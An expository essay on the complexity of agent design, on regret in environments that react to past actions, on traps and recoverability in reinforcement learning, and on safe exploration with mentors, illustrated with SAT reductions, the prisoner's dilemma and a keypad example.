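SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of *true* and *false* to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Laurence and colleagues turn any such formula into a deterministic environment with the states x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, *success* and *failure*. In state xᵢ the agent sets the variable xᵢ by choosing the action *true* or *false*, and the environment moves on to the next variable either way. After the last choice, τ returns *success* if the values chosen during the run make the formula true, and *failure* otherwise. Some agent can therefore reach *success* exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

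Take the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂)", which is true when exactly one of the two variables is true. Then

τ(x₁ –true→ x₂ –false→) = {success}

τ(x₁ –false→ x₂ –false→) = {failure}

Both runs end in the same state and action, so the environment is history-dependent. The translation relies on this because in a Markov environment, the states would have to record the values chosen so far, which could take about 2ⁿ states for n variables.

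Deterministic agent design is in NP because the agent has only one run. A list of its actions is therefore a proof that it succeeds, and checking the proof requires evaluating τ once for each action.

Many searches that seem unrelated to agents fit this pattern. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) introduces NP-complete problems with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. As an environment, this would be a game in which the agent names one new user at a time and loses as soon as it names someone who isn't friends with everyone already named. No known method is significantly faster than trying all the groups. The post adds that tens of thousands of problems are equivalent in the sense that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them, including deterministic agent design.

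The problem moves from NP to PSPACE when an opponent sets every second variable. The question is then whether there is a value for x₁ such that, for every value of y₁, there is a value for x₂ such that, for every value of y₂, and so on, the formula is true. Statements of this form are called quantified formulas, and deciding whether they are true is PSPACE-complete. The agent's actions set the x's, and nondeterminism sets the y's, since τ allows both values each time.

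The order of the choices now matters. Suppose again that exactly one of two variables must be true. If the opponent sets the first variable and the agent sets the second, the agent always succeeds by choosing the opposite value. If the agent goes first, the opponent copies its choice and the agent fails. A successful agent may need a different reply to every sequence of moves by the opponent. A proof that lists all these replies is no longer of manageable length, so the argument for NP no longer works.

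Memory is less of a problem than time. A computer can carry out the backward recursion one run at a time, going back to the last untried option whenever a run ends. However many runs there are, it stores only the current run and what it has already tried at each step. Nondeterministic agent design is therefore in PSPACE.

### Three states and two actions

Stewart proves that agent design is PSPACE-complete even for environments with only three states and two actions.

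Quantified formulas show why. Let the states be *true*, *false* and *success*, and let the agent's actions be *true* and *false*. Each action sets one of the agent's variables, and the state that follows gives the opponent's value for the next variable. After the final action, τ evaluates the formula and returns *success* if it is true and *false* otherwise. The current state records only the opponent's latest choice, but τ can use the earlier ones because they are in the run. Stewart's own proof follows the same plan with alternating Turing machines, theoretical computers whose calculations branch like a game between two players. There, the three states stand for a left branch, a right branch and acceptance.

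The proof depends on Stewart's separate limit b. Laurence and colleagues set the limit at the number of states times the number of actions, so an environment with three states and two actions would end after six actions, which is few enough to check by hand.

Stewart's full classification, which is the same for achievement and maintenance tasks, looks like this:

| | One action | Two or more actions |
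|---|---|---|
| One state | trivial | trivial |
| Two states | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Three or more states | co-NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

With two states, one of them the goal, nondeterminism hardly matters. A run that reaches the goal has already succeeded, so the agent only has to plan for the single run that has stayed in the other state, and a list of actions is enough. An example is a lock with the states *closed* and *open*, two buttons, and a program that accepts only some sequences of presses. There are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of 40 presses. If there is only one action, the agent has no choices, and it succeeds unless the opponent has a run that avoids the goal. One such run proves that the agent cannot guarantee success, so the problem is in co-NP.

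Since people usually want to avoid bad states for a long time, Stewart also considers runs of up to 2ᵇ actions. Every entry in the table then moves up to the corresponding class with exponential limits, so P becomes exponential time and PSPACE becomes exponential space. Some problems solvable in exponential time are proven to be unsolvable in polynomial time, so no polynomial-time method can exist for these long runs, even with two states and one action. This conclusion is firmer than those for short runs because it holds whether or not P equals NP.

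Maintenance tasks also need a rule against stopping early. Stewart's definition, read literally, lets the agent stop at any time, and an agent that stops at once never enters a bad state unless it started in one. Laurence and colleagues therefore require the agent to continue as long as some action is possible. They also send an agent that attempts a forbidden action to a bad state, so that it can't end the run that way.

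### With no limit on the number of actions

The undecidability results rest on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. For any program P, we can define an environment in which the agent can only wait. After the nth wait, τ runs P for n steps and returns *finished* if P has halted by then and *running* if it hasn't. An agent can reach *finished* exactly when P halts, so a method that could tell whether any agent can succeed at any given achievement task would also solve the halting problem.

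This environment is deterministic, with two states and one action. It depends on history only through the number of steps taken so far, but that is enough to make the problem undecidable. In a finite Markov environment, the same question is easy to answer even without a limit, because the agent can rank positions by their distance from the goal.

Achievement tasks are at least semi-decidable. Each action has finitely many possible results, so an agent that reaches the goal on every run must do so within some fixed number of actions. This follows from König's lemma, by which a tree with finitely many branches at each point and no infinite path is finite. A program can therefore check whether any agent can succeed within one action, then two, then three, and so on, stopping if it finds that one can and running forever if none can.

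For maintenance, *finished* becomes a bad state instead of a goal. The agent can avoid it forever exactly when P never halts. If a program could confirm every case in which the agent can succeed, we could run it alongside P and eventually learn whether P halts. So maintenance isn't semi-decidable. A search can only confirm that the agent can't succeed, by finding a number of actions within which the opponent can force the agent into a bad state.

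### Other standards and simpler agents

The problem is easier if the agent has to succeed on only one possible run. The opponent effectively becomes a partner, and a single successful run proves that the agent can succeed. According to Stewart, this version is NP-complete with a limit on the number of actions, even with one action and three states, because the partner can set the variables of the formula.

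The difficulty of deciding whether an agent can succeed with probability above p depends on p. For p = 0, the agent only has to succeed on some run, so the problem is NP-complete. If the opponent makes ten choices, each decided by a fair coin, every possible run has a probability of at least 1/1,024, so an agent that succeeds with probability above 1,023/1,024 must succeed on every run. The problem with p close to 1 therefore includes the problem of succeeding on every run, and is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in PSPACE. It is also in PSPACE if a short program supplies the probabilities, because the search that explores one run at a time can take averages instead of minimums.

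Complicated goals make little difference to how hard the problem is. Wooldridge and Dunne also considered tasks that offer several goals, each with its own condition, such as entering by the door without setting off the alarm or by the window without breaking the glass. Laurence and colleagues report that in history-dependent environments with limited runs, any task built from achievement and maintenance tasks using "and", "or" and "not" is exactly as hard as a plain achievement task, unless the combination is always true or always false.

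In nondeterministic environments, it is apparently easier to determine whether a reactive agent, whose memory is restricted, can succeed than whether any agent can. Laurence and colleagues show that the reactive-agent problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class that lies between NP and PSPACE. This class contains questions of the form "is there a choice that no reply can defeat?", where both the choice and the reply are short enough to write down.

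Their proof again uses formulas. The agent sets x₁, the opponent sets y₁, the agent sets x₂, and so on, in states named after the variables. Suppose the formula requires x₂ to equal y₁. An agent with full memory can copy the opponent's choice, but a reactive agent fails because it takes the same action in state x₂ whatever y₁ was. A reactive agent can succeed exactly when some fixed values for the x's make the formula true for all values of the y's.

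A reactive agent is easier to search for because its program is short, with one action per state. This advantage disappears in deterministic environments, where the problem is NP-complete for both reactive agents and agents with full memory. Letting the agent see the last k states doesn't help either. If every state lasts for k steps, an agent that remembers k states sees only the current one when it has to choose.

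An oblivious agent knows only how many actions it has taken. Deciding whether such an agent can succeed in a nondeterministic environment is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the number of actions is limited. Without a limit, the problem is PSPACE-hard even in Markov environments, if the agent has to reach one state while avoiding another. The first result allows history-dependent environments, so the added difficulty comes from removing the limit. In history-dependent environments with no limit, the problem is undecidable.

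### What the hardness results mean

All of the hardness results for limited runs assume that τ is given as a short program. If τ were instead given as a table covering every history, backward recursion would be fast relative to the size of the table, but the table can be far larger than the program. For example, a formula with 40 variables fits on a page, but if the agent and an opponent take turns setting the variables, the table has to cover about a trillion complete runs.

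The difficulty is more than a matter of bookkeeping, because people do describe environments by short rules. The rules of chess take a few pages, and nobody has a list of all chess games. A short description can also stand for a huge table without any history dependence. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studies planning problems in which each action has a list of facts that must hold beforehand and a list of facts that it changes. These environments are deterministic and Markov, but the problem is still PSPACE-complete in general, because 40 yes-or-no facts can describe 2⁴⁰ states. Moving the history into the state turns a history-dependent problem into something like one of these planning problems, without making it easier.

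Limiting how τ uses the history does help. If the response depends only on the last m steps, for a fixed m, the number of situations to consider grows polynomially with the number of states and actions. Stewart, too, suggests that useful restrictions will have to concern τ, but notes that requiring its program to run in linear time does not make the problem easier.

A designer can't always tell from the program whether such a restriction holds. Suppose we add a variable at the start of the environment for SAT that must be true for the formula to be true. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the last step always leads to *failure* and the environment is Markov. If some assignment does, the environment is not Markov, because the same last state and action lead to *success* or *failure* depending on whether the first variable is true. So even checking whether an environment is Markov can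 be as hard as SAT.

It is not fully known how hard SAT is. Computational Complexity describes P versus NP as still open in December 2026, and if the two were equal, deterministic agent design would have a polynomial-time method. NP-completeness also doesn't imply that the time must grow exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the assumption that SAT requires exponential time even when each condition in the formula involves only three variables. According to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026), OpenAI says that its models have disproved this hypothesis. A running time can be less than exponential without being polynomial. For example, 2 to the power √n eventually falls below every exponential but exceeds every polynomial. The undecidability results don't depend on how hard SAT is.

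The results are also about the worst case. A class of environments counts as hard if some of its members are hard, even when most are easy. Stewart grants that SAT programs handle quite large practical problems well, but says such methods can't handle PSPACE-complete problems, calling them "exponentially harder". This claim is stronger than the theorems, which show that any method for all three-state environments would also solve every other problem in PSPACE. They don't rule out a method that works on the environments somebody cares about.

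Knowing that a successful agent exists doesn't give us a usable one. Laurence and colleagues warn that its program may be exponentially long unless there is a concise way to encode the right action for each run. But in an environment with limited runs, a short program can always succeed if any agent can. Before each action, it searches the remaining possibilities and takes an action after which success is still guaranteed, but each search may take exponentially long. A fast method for agent design would make this program fast too, because the program could use it to check, for each possible action, whether success is still guaranteed from every state that might follow. With three states and two actions, this takes at most six checks per decision.

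Unless all of PSPACE collapses into Σ₂ᵖ, which few complexity theorists expect, there are environments in which some agent is certain to succeed, but every such agent is either too long to write down or too slow to use. If there were always a short, fast program that succeeds whenever some agent can, we could answer any agent design question by asking whether there is a short, fast program that no sequence of moves by the opponent defeats. That question belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, so all of PSPACE would collapse into Σ₂ᵖ.

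## Learning in an environment that reacts to past actions

An agent that doesn't know how its environment responds to its actions has to learn from experience. We can judge how well it learned by how much better it would have done by acting differently. In a history-dependent environment, that difference depends on whether we hold the environment's responses fixed or let them change with the actions.

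### Two kinds of regret

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds against an opponent who cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects in every later round. If the agent always defects, the opponent cooperates in the first round and defects in the other nine.

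| | Payoff over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| always defecting, as the agent did | 5 + 9 · 1 = 14 |
| always cooperating, against the same recorded responses | 3 + 9 · 0 = 3 |
| always cooperating, with the opponent reacting to it | 10 · 3 = 30 |

Ordinary regret compares the agent's result with that of the best single action against the opponent's recorded responses. Defecting is the best action against those responses, so the agent's ordinary regret is 0. Policy regret accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to the alternative, so it is 30 − 14 = 16.

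Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define both in terms of losses. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t, a number between 0 and 1 that can depend on every action so far. If the agent's actions over T rounds are X₁, …, X_T, then

ordinary regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min_y Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)

policy regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min_y Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

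with expected values if the agent acts at random. Ordinary regret replaces only the latest action in each round. Its baseline is therefore the loss of a player who secretly plays y while the opponent goes on reacting to X₁, X₂ and so on, which can't happen. If the loss depends only on the current action, as when somebody decides each morning whether to take an umbrella, the two kinds of regret are equal.

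A learner can lower its ordinary regret by making the alternatives worse. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an algorithm that finds an action after which the opponent always assigns the maximum possible loss to every action, and then keeps playing that action. The algorithm does terribly, but its regret stops growing because every alternative now looks just as bad. Similarly, because the agent that always defects did so in the first round, cooperating would have earned it nothing in the next nine.

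The prisoner's dilemma example comes from de Farias and Megiddo's *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. They point out that algorithms that minimize ordinary regret learn to always defect, and that a player would deeply regret this after learning that the opponent had been playing tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

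Policy regret also depends on which alternatives we allow. Against the opponent who never forgives, the best sequence is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, which earns 27 + 5 = 32. If we allow every sequence as an alternative, always defecting has a policy regret of 18 and always cooperating has 2. Unless I say otherwise, the policy regret results below compare the agent only with constant actions.

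### Opponents who never forget

A learner usually counts as successful if its regret is sublinear, meaning that regret per round tends to 0 as the number of rounds grows. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory.

To prove this, take any learner and let y be an action that it takes in the first round with probability p > 0. Define an environment in which the first round has a loss of 0. Every later round has a loss of 1 if the first action was y and 0 if it wasn't, whatever the agent does later. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1). Always taking some other action would have given a total loss of 0, so the policy regret is at least p(T − 1). With k actions, the learner must take at least one of them first with probability 1/k or more, so choosing that action as y makes the policy regret at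 least (T − 1)/k. The ordinary regret is 0, because in each round all actions have the same loss.

All that matters after the first round is whether the first action was y, but that matters forever.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari also describe an environment designed to defeat a particular algorithm. EXP3, a popular learning method, keeps a probability for each action and updates it after each loss. Suppose the environment repeats these calculations and makes each action's loss equal to its current probability. The probabilities then become nearly equal, and the learner loses about 1/k per round, whereas the loss per round from always repeating one action would tend to 0. The losses depend only on past actions, although whoever designed the environment had to know the algorithm. (A later section considers environments that respond to the policy itself.)

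### Repeating each action

Learning is possible if the opponent's memory is limited, meaning that the loss in each round depends only on the agent's current action and the m actions before it. For tit-for-tat, m = 1. m is also 1 when the agent incurs an extra loss each time it switches actions.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari show how to adapt any learner with low ordinary regret to an opponent that remembers only the agent's last m actions. The learner picks an action, the agent repeats it for τ rounds, and the learner then receives the average loss over this batch as the loss for a single round. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers only the repeated action, so the losses are the same as if the agent had always taken it.

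Suppose the agent plays against a tit-for-tat opponent in batches of ten rounds, repeating one action throughout each batch. A batch of cooperation that follows a batch of defection earns 0 + 9 · 3 = 27. A batch of defection that follows a batch of cooperation earns 5 + 9 · 1 = 14. These batches average 2.7 and 1.4 per round, so the agent learns to cooperate. If it compared the two actions in single rounds against the same opponent move, defecting would always look better.

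If the original learner's ordinary regret after J rounds is at most R(J), and τ is greater than m, then the adapted learner's policy regret after T rounds is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the original learner's regret over T/τ batches, multiplied by τ because each batch lasts τ rounds. The second term covers the m misleading rounds at the start of each batch, and the third covers an unfinished batch at the end. For many learners, R(J) is of order √J, so the first term is of order √(τT). Longer batches increase the first term and reduce the second. When τ is of order T^(1/3), both are of order T^(2/3).

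For example, with a million rounds, m = 1, R(J) = √J and batches of 100, the bound is 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. The corresponding bound on ordinary regret is only 1,000. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that later work on switching costs showed that no learner that sees only its own losses can achieve regret below order T^(2/3), so some of this extra regret is unavoidable. The agent doesn't need to know m, because the batches get longer as T grows and eventually exceed m.

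The earlier algorithm by de Farias and Megiddo chooses among strategies instead of single actions, and each time it returns to a strategy, it follows that strategy for one round longer. They prove that in the long run it does as well as the best of the strategies if the opponent is "flexible", meaning that the average payoff from following any one strategy for long enough tends to a value that doesn't depend on what happened before. A tit-for-tat player is flexible towards constant cooperation and constant defection. An opponent who never forgives a defection isn't flexible, because constant cooperation earns 3 per round before the first defection and nothing after it. After trying defection for a while against that opponent, a learner will find that defecting earns 1 per round and cooperating earns 0, so it will settle for 1 when it could have had 3.

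### When avoiding one kind of regret causes the other

A learner with low policy regret can still have high ordinary regret. In the ten-round game, always cooperating earns 30, but defecting against the ten recorded acts of cooperation would have earned 50, so the agent that always cooperates has a policy regret of 0 and an ordinary regret of 20. The agent that always defects has a policy regret of 16 and an ordinary regret of 0.

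Arora, Dinitz and colleagues state a theorem that such conflicts can be unavoidable even when the opponent remembers only two actions. In their example, an agent that has just played the same action twice gets 1/2 for repeating it and 1 for switching. If its last two actions differed, it gets 0 whatever it does. Constant play earns 1/2 per round, but it has linear ordinary regret because switching in any given round would have earned 1. They conclude that every sequence of actions has linear regret of at least one of the two kinds.

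The example doesn't work with these payoffs. An agent that repeats the cycle A, A, B, B gets 1 and 0 in alternate rounds, which is the same average as constant play. A fixed action against its recorded history would have earned only 3/8 per round, so the agent has neither policy regret nor ordinary regret. Raising the payoff for repetition from 1/2 to 3/4 fixes the example, because the cycle then earns 1/4 less per round than constant play. To avoid policy regret, an agent must now repeat its previous action in nearly every round, which gives it linear ordinary regret because switching would have earned more.

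Arora, Dinitz and colleagues doubt that this conflict is common in practice, because most opponents are trying to do well for themselves, not to cause regret. They call a learning algorithm stable if changing the opponent's last few moves has little effect on what the algorithm does next, and they show that EXP3 is stable. If both players use stable algorithms with sublinear ordinary regret, their policy regret is also sublinear when measured against alternatives that change only a player's last few actions.

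In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners end up defecting nearly all the time. Neither would have gained by always cooperating, because the other would still have learned to defect. Ordinary regret is therefore a good guide against opponents who react slowly, but a poor one against tit-for-tat players, who react at once.

### Traps

In all of these examples, the alternatives are single actions or short lists of strategies. In general reinforcement learning, every policy is an alternative, so policy regret compares the agent with the best policy, as if the environment had responded to that policy from the start. The main obstacle to keeping this regret low is the trap, a situation from which the agent can no longer achieve the best long-run reward.

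Suppose an employee arrives at a keypad door every morning and earns a reward of 1 for each day they get in. Every try succeeds with probability 1/2, and they can try several times in a morning. If the number of failures in one morning reaches a certain limit, the keypad locks forever. The employee doesn't know whether there is a limit or what it is.

| Limit | Best policy | Long-run reward per day |
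|---|---|---|
| 3 failures | at most two tries | 3/4 |
| 4 failures | at most three tries | 7/8 |
| none | keep trying until the door opens | 1 |

As with the alarm, the employee can find the limit only by reaching it. An employee who never makes a third try is safe if the limit is 3, but gives up 1/4 per day if there is no limit. To earn 1 per day when there is no limit, an employee has to keep making third tries, and eventually one will fail. If the limit is 3, the keypad then locks and the long-run reward is 0. Until a third try fails, the employee can't tell the two cases apart, so no policy is best in both.

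Leike gives a simpler example with two environments. In one, the first action α leads to a reward of 0 forever and β leads to a reward of 1 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Whichever action an agent picks first, it has a regret of m after m steps in one of the environments. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected regret of m/2 in both.

A trap can also be a missed opportunity. In an example from de Farias and Megiddo, two players repeatedly show heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the choices differ and loses 1 if they match. The opponent plays at random for the first s rounds. If the agent's choices in those rounds match a secret sequence, the opponent shows tails in every later round, so the agent can win them all. Otherwise the opponent continues to play at random, and the agent's average payoff is 0 whatever it does. For s = 20, the agent has one chance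 to pick the right sequence out of about a million, and nothing it observes in those rounds helps it guess.

### Environments where an agent can recover

In *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (2006), Ryabko and Hutter proved that learning is possible in a large class of history-dependent environments without traps, and they extended the result in a 2008 paper. They measure success by long-run average reward per step.

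An environment is recoverable if, after any finite history, some policy can still achieve the best long-run average reward. Ryabko and Hutter measure the long-run average by its upper limit, the highest level it keeps returning to.

Value-stability also requires fast recovery. Suppose person A takes k actions, perhaps all bad, and then learns how the environment works, while person B acts optimally from the start. From then on, A must be able to keep up with B except for a one-off loss d(k), where d(k)/k tends to 0 as k grows. A may also be unlucky in a random environment, so the definition allows an extra loss of ε per step. The probability of losing more than this must shrink quickly with time, at a rate that doesn't depend on the history.

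The difference is easy to see if the keypad locks for a limited time. Suppose that the limit is 3.

| After the third failure, the keypad locks | Recoverable | Value-stable |
|---|---|---|
| for a week | yes | yes |
| for as long as the employee has worked there so far | yes | no |
| forever | no | no |

In the second row, a mistake on day k leads to k further days at the door. The employee can always return to 3/4 per day eventually, but the loss grows in proportion to k.

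Ryabko and Hutter prove two theorems about any list of possible environments, finite or infinite:

- if all of them are value-stable, there is a single policy whose average reward converges to the best possible value in whichever of them is the true one;
- if all of them are recoverable, there is a single policy whose average reward comes arbitrarily close to the best upper limit again and again, though it may fall in between.

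The list can include environments that no finite POMDP can describe, but it can't include every value-stable environment. Suppose an agent has to predict a sequence of zeros and ones. Every such sequence is a value-stable environment, because an agent that knows the sequence can start predicting correctly at any time. But for every deterministic policy, there is a sequence on which all its predictions are wrong. The set of all sequences is too large to list, though it is possible to list the sequences that computer programs can generate.

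### A learner that alternates between exploiting and testing

The policy in the first theorem takes the first environment on the list as its working hypothesis and acts optimally for it until its average reward is close to what that environment should give. Then it tests the first environment on the list that should give a higher average, by acting as if that one were true. If the reward falls short, it rejects the tested environment and moves on to the next. If the reward is as high as it should be, the working hypothesis will turn out to be wrong, since no policy could earn that much for long under that hypothesis. After each test the policy returns to exploiting its working hypothesis, and each time it tries to get closer to the averages the environments should give.

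Suppose the keypad locks for a week and the true limit is 5. The employee's list contains limits 3, 4, 5 and so on. They start with limit 3 and make at most two tries each morning. To test limit 4, which would give 7/8 per day, they make up to three tries. On some morning all three fail and the keypad doesn't lock, which rules out limit 3. A fourth failure later rules out limit 4 in the same way. When they test limit 6, a fifth failure locks the keypad for a week, which rules out limit 6 and everything above it. The lost week doesn't affect the long-run average. If the keypad locked forever, the same method would lock the employee out permanently.

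In random environments, an observation may be unlikely under a hypothesis without contradicting it. The learner therefore divides the probability of the whole history under each hypothesis by a weighted average of its probabilities under all the hypotheses. It rejects a hypothesis when this ratio becomes too small.

Ryabko and Hutter use an example with two actions to show that fast recovery matters. Action *a* always earns 1. In one environment, *b* always earns 0. In each of the others, *b* earns 2 once the agent has taken *a* at least s times and has taken *b* more times in a row than it has taken *a* in total, where s differs between environments. To find the reward of 2, an agent has to keep making runs of *b* that are longer than its total number of *a*'s. If *b* always earns 0, at least half of all the agent's steps have earned nothing by the end of each run. Its average reward therefore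 keeps falling to 1/2 or below, although always taking *a* would earn 1. In each of these environments, an agent can recover from k actions with a loss of about k, which is just too slow for the theorem.

Value-stability is sufficient but not necessary for a successful policy to exist. If we remove the environment in which *b* is worthless, a successful policy exists for the remaining environments, although none of them is value-stable.

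Arora, Dekel and Tewari note that limited memory serves the same purpose in their work as fast recovery does in Ryabko and Hutter's, since an opponent who forgets a mistake can't keep punishing it. Arora et al.'s algorithm is practical, and they give a rate at which its regret falls. Ryabko and Hutter's policy covers far more environments, but it takes too much computation to run, and their theorem doesn't estimate how long learning takes.

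### What is left when mistakes are permanent

For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter replace the best value with a worst-case value, the average reward that an agent can guarantee after any history. Under a matching condition on how fast the agent can return to this level, a single policy earns at least the worst-case value in every environment on the list.

If the keypad can lock forever, the worst-case value is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing useful. If a porter also lets the employee in every fourth day, the worst-case value is 1/4. The theorem then guarantees an average of 1/4, but an employee who had already locked the keypad would get the same, so the guarantee doesn't require the learner to avoid the lockout. An employee who knows the limit is at least 2 can do better by never making more than one try.

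### Why a Bayes-optimal agent can stop learning

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment, and updates these probabilities as it observes what happens. A Bayes-optimal agent always follows the policy with the highest expected reward according to its current probabilities. The agent may not end up acting optimally in the true environment, even though this way of choosing a policy takes the value of information into account.

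Suppose a familiar action earns a reward of 1/2 per step. Under the agent's prior, an unfamiliar action leads to a reward of 1 per step forever with probability 0.1 and to 0 forever with probability 0.9. Its expected reward is only 0.1 per step, so the agent never tries it and never updates these probabilities. If the unfamiliar action would actually lead to 1, the agent forever earns 1/2 less per step than it could have.

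Leike uses the same idea to justify almost any behaviour. Suppose a computable policy always has an expected reward of at least some small amount, and a prior gives most of its weight to environments where any departure from this policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. Following the policy is then the only Bayes-optimal choice, and doing so never produces evidence against the expected punishment. With such a prior, an agent predicting a sequence of zeros and ones may get only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing.

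Agents can also fail without strange priors. Leike reports Laurent Orseau's proof that if the possible environments include all computable ones, every Bayes-optimal agent fails to become optimal in some of them. At some point the agent judges that its current behaviour is good enough and that further exploration isn't worthwhile. If the environment then changes, for example by opening a path that was blocked each time the agent tried it, the agent never finds out.

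### Thompson sampling

An agent can avoid this by acting on one hypothesis at a time. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study an agent that repeats these steps:

1. pick an environment at random, according to the current probabilities;
2. follow the best policy for that environment over one effective horizon, the number of steps that carry nearly all the weight under discounting;
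3. update the probabilities and pick again.

The agent commits for a whole horizon (44 steps in the earlier example with a discount factor γ of 0.9) because some discoveries take many consecutive steps, and it might never make them if it changed its plan at every step.

Leike and colleagues prove that if the true environment is on the agent's list, the expected gap between the value of its policy and the optimal value tends to 0. The environments can be history-dependent, stochastic and only partially observable. The keypad that locks for a week, with a true limit of 5, shows roughly why. If an employee picks limit 6, they will fail five times on some morning, and the lockout will rule out limit 6. An employee who picks limit 3 stops after two tries and learns nothing. But the probability of limit 5 never falls to 0, so they keep picking it from time to time, and four failures without a lockout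 then rule out limits 3 and 4.

The result is about averages over what might happen, and the agent may go on making mistakes forever. Leike and colleagues give an example in which a path to a higher reward might open after any step but never does. Because the path might always have opened since the agent last looked, the agent checks it infinitely often. The checks become rarer, but the agent loses a fixed amount of reward each time.

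For regret to be sublinear, the environment must again let the agent recover. Leike and colleagues compare an agent that acts as badly as possible until time t, and optimally afterward, with one that acts optimally throughout. The difference in their value from time t on must tend to 0 as t grows. This requirement is strong if γ is fixed, because a week at a locked door loses the agent the same share of the total on day 10,000 as on day 10. It is much weaker if the agent looks further ahead over time, because a week then matters less and less. If the horizon grows, but more slowly than time, the requirement is met by every finite POMDP in which the agent can always get from any state to any other.

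Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward in the short run. Suppose an agent can choose among 101 actions. The first always earns 0.99, one of the others always earns 1, and the remaining 99 earn nothing. A Thompson sampling agent that picks a new hypothesis at every step tries about 50 of the worthless actions before it finds the best one. If the agent will act only 100 times, the Bayes-optimal choice is to take the first action every time, even though it then never learns which action is best. Its total regret is 1 instead of about 50.

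### Is recoverability a fair assumption?

The strongest reason to assume recoverability is that without some assumption of this kind, no learning method can guarantee a good result. An unexplored action might lead to a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever, and the agent may have no way to tell which before trying it. Recoverability is also a reasonable assumption in many settings. For example, a chess player who loses can start another game, and a program that trains in a simulator can be reset.

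Learning by trial and error often fails when mistakes can't be undone. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object that nearly all of learning theory assumes agents can recover from any error, which lets algorithms try every behaviour. A self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Some researchers avoid the assumption by judging an agent only against what it can still achieve from its current situation, but then an agent that has ruined everything counts as a success, because it has no better option left.

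Leike and colleagues concede this about their own result on Thompson sampling. If setting the limit too high locks the keypad forever, the employee will eventually do so. All policies are equally good from then on, so the employee's is optimal. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment must explore even the traps, since any of them might contain something valuable. Leike quotes Toby Ord's summary that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal.

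Recoverability is also too weak in one respect. By Ryabko and Hutter's definition, a keypad that locks for a thousand years is value-stable, because the loss is fixed and does not affect an average taken over infinite time. A person locked out that long would never get in. I think the assumption is best understood as a limit on where the theorems apply, and even there, the length of recovery relative to the agent's available time matters in practice.

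Recent work therefore protects the agent in other ways. Plaut and colleagues let it ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. The agent acts on its own in familiar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. This requires a measure of how similar two states are and the assumption that what the agent has learned in one state is a good guide to similar ones.

Plaut and colleagues prove that both the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks can then be sublinear, even with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states. They define regret by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, in the states the mentor would have reached. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, its regret therefore includes the reward it lost by doing so, even if it then does as well as the trap allows.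 In the keypad example, the employee would ask a colleague before making a third try.

The guarantee is only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor, who may not be very good. It also requires the environment to be Markov, so for a history-dependent environment the state would have to include the relevant history, and someone would have to specify which histories are similar. Learning can also be slow. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, the regret bound grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, the bound is about 32,000 for n = 1 and about 530,000 for n = 10.

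*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) combines mentors with a Bayesian agent that believes it could receive a very large negative reward. The agent follows its own Bayes-optimal policy while the expected value is reasonably high, which indicates that it is in a well-understood situation, and otherwise defers to a mentor. Here, the prior that stops an ordinary Bayesian agent from exploring serves as a safety measure, and the mentors make up for some of what the agent would otherwise never learn.

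Other proposals do without a mentor. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents that plan for the worst case in environments with traps, an approach the next section covers. Plaut's *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) lets the agent abstain from acting. Many learning algorithms are optimistic and try whatever might be best, assuming that later gains will make up for early mistakes. An optimistic employee who has failed twice tries a third time because there may be no limit. An employee who can abstain goes home and tries again the next morning, losing at most one day's reward.

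## Choosing when the outcomes have no known probabilities

An employee who has failed twice at the keypad could decide whether to try again if they knew how likely a third failure was to lock the door. Often nobody has measured such a probability, and any number the employee picked would be a guess. When an agent faces several possibilities and assigns no probabilities to them, economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

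The function τ lists the possible next states but leaves out anything else the agent knows. Suppose each try at a lock works with an unknown probability between 1/4 and 1/2. A set of probability distributions can express this range, but the set {outside, inside} can't, and neither can a single μ, which gives each outcome one probability. Let M(r) be the set of distributions over next states that are possible after a run r that ends in an action. If M(r) always has exactly one member, the environment is stochastic in the ordinary sense. If M(r) contains every distribution over the states in τ(r), the agent knows only which states can come next.

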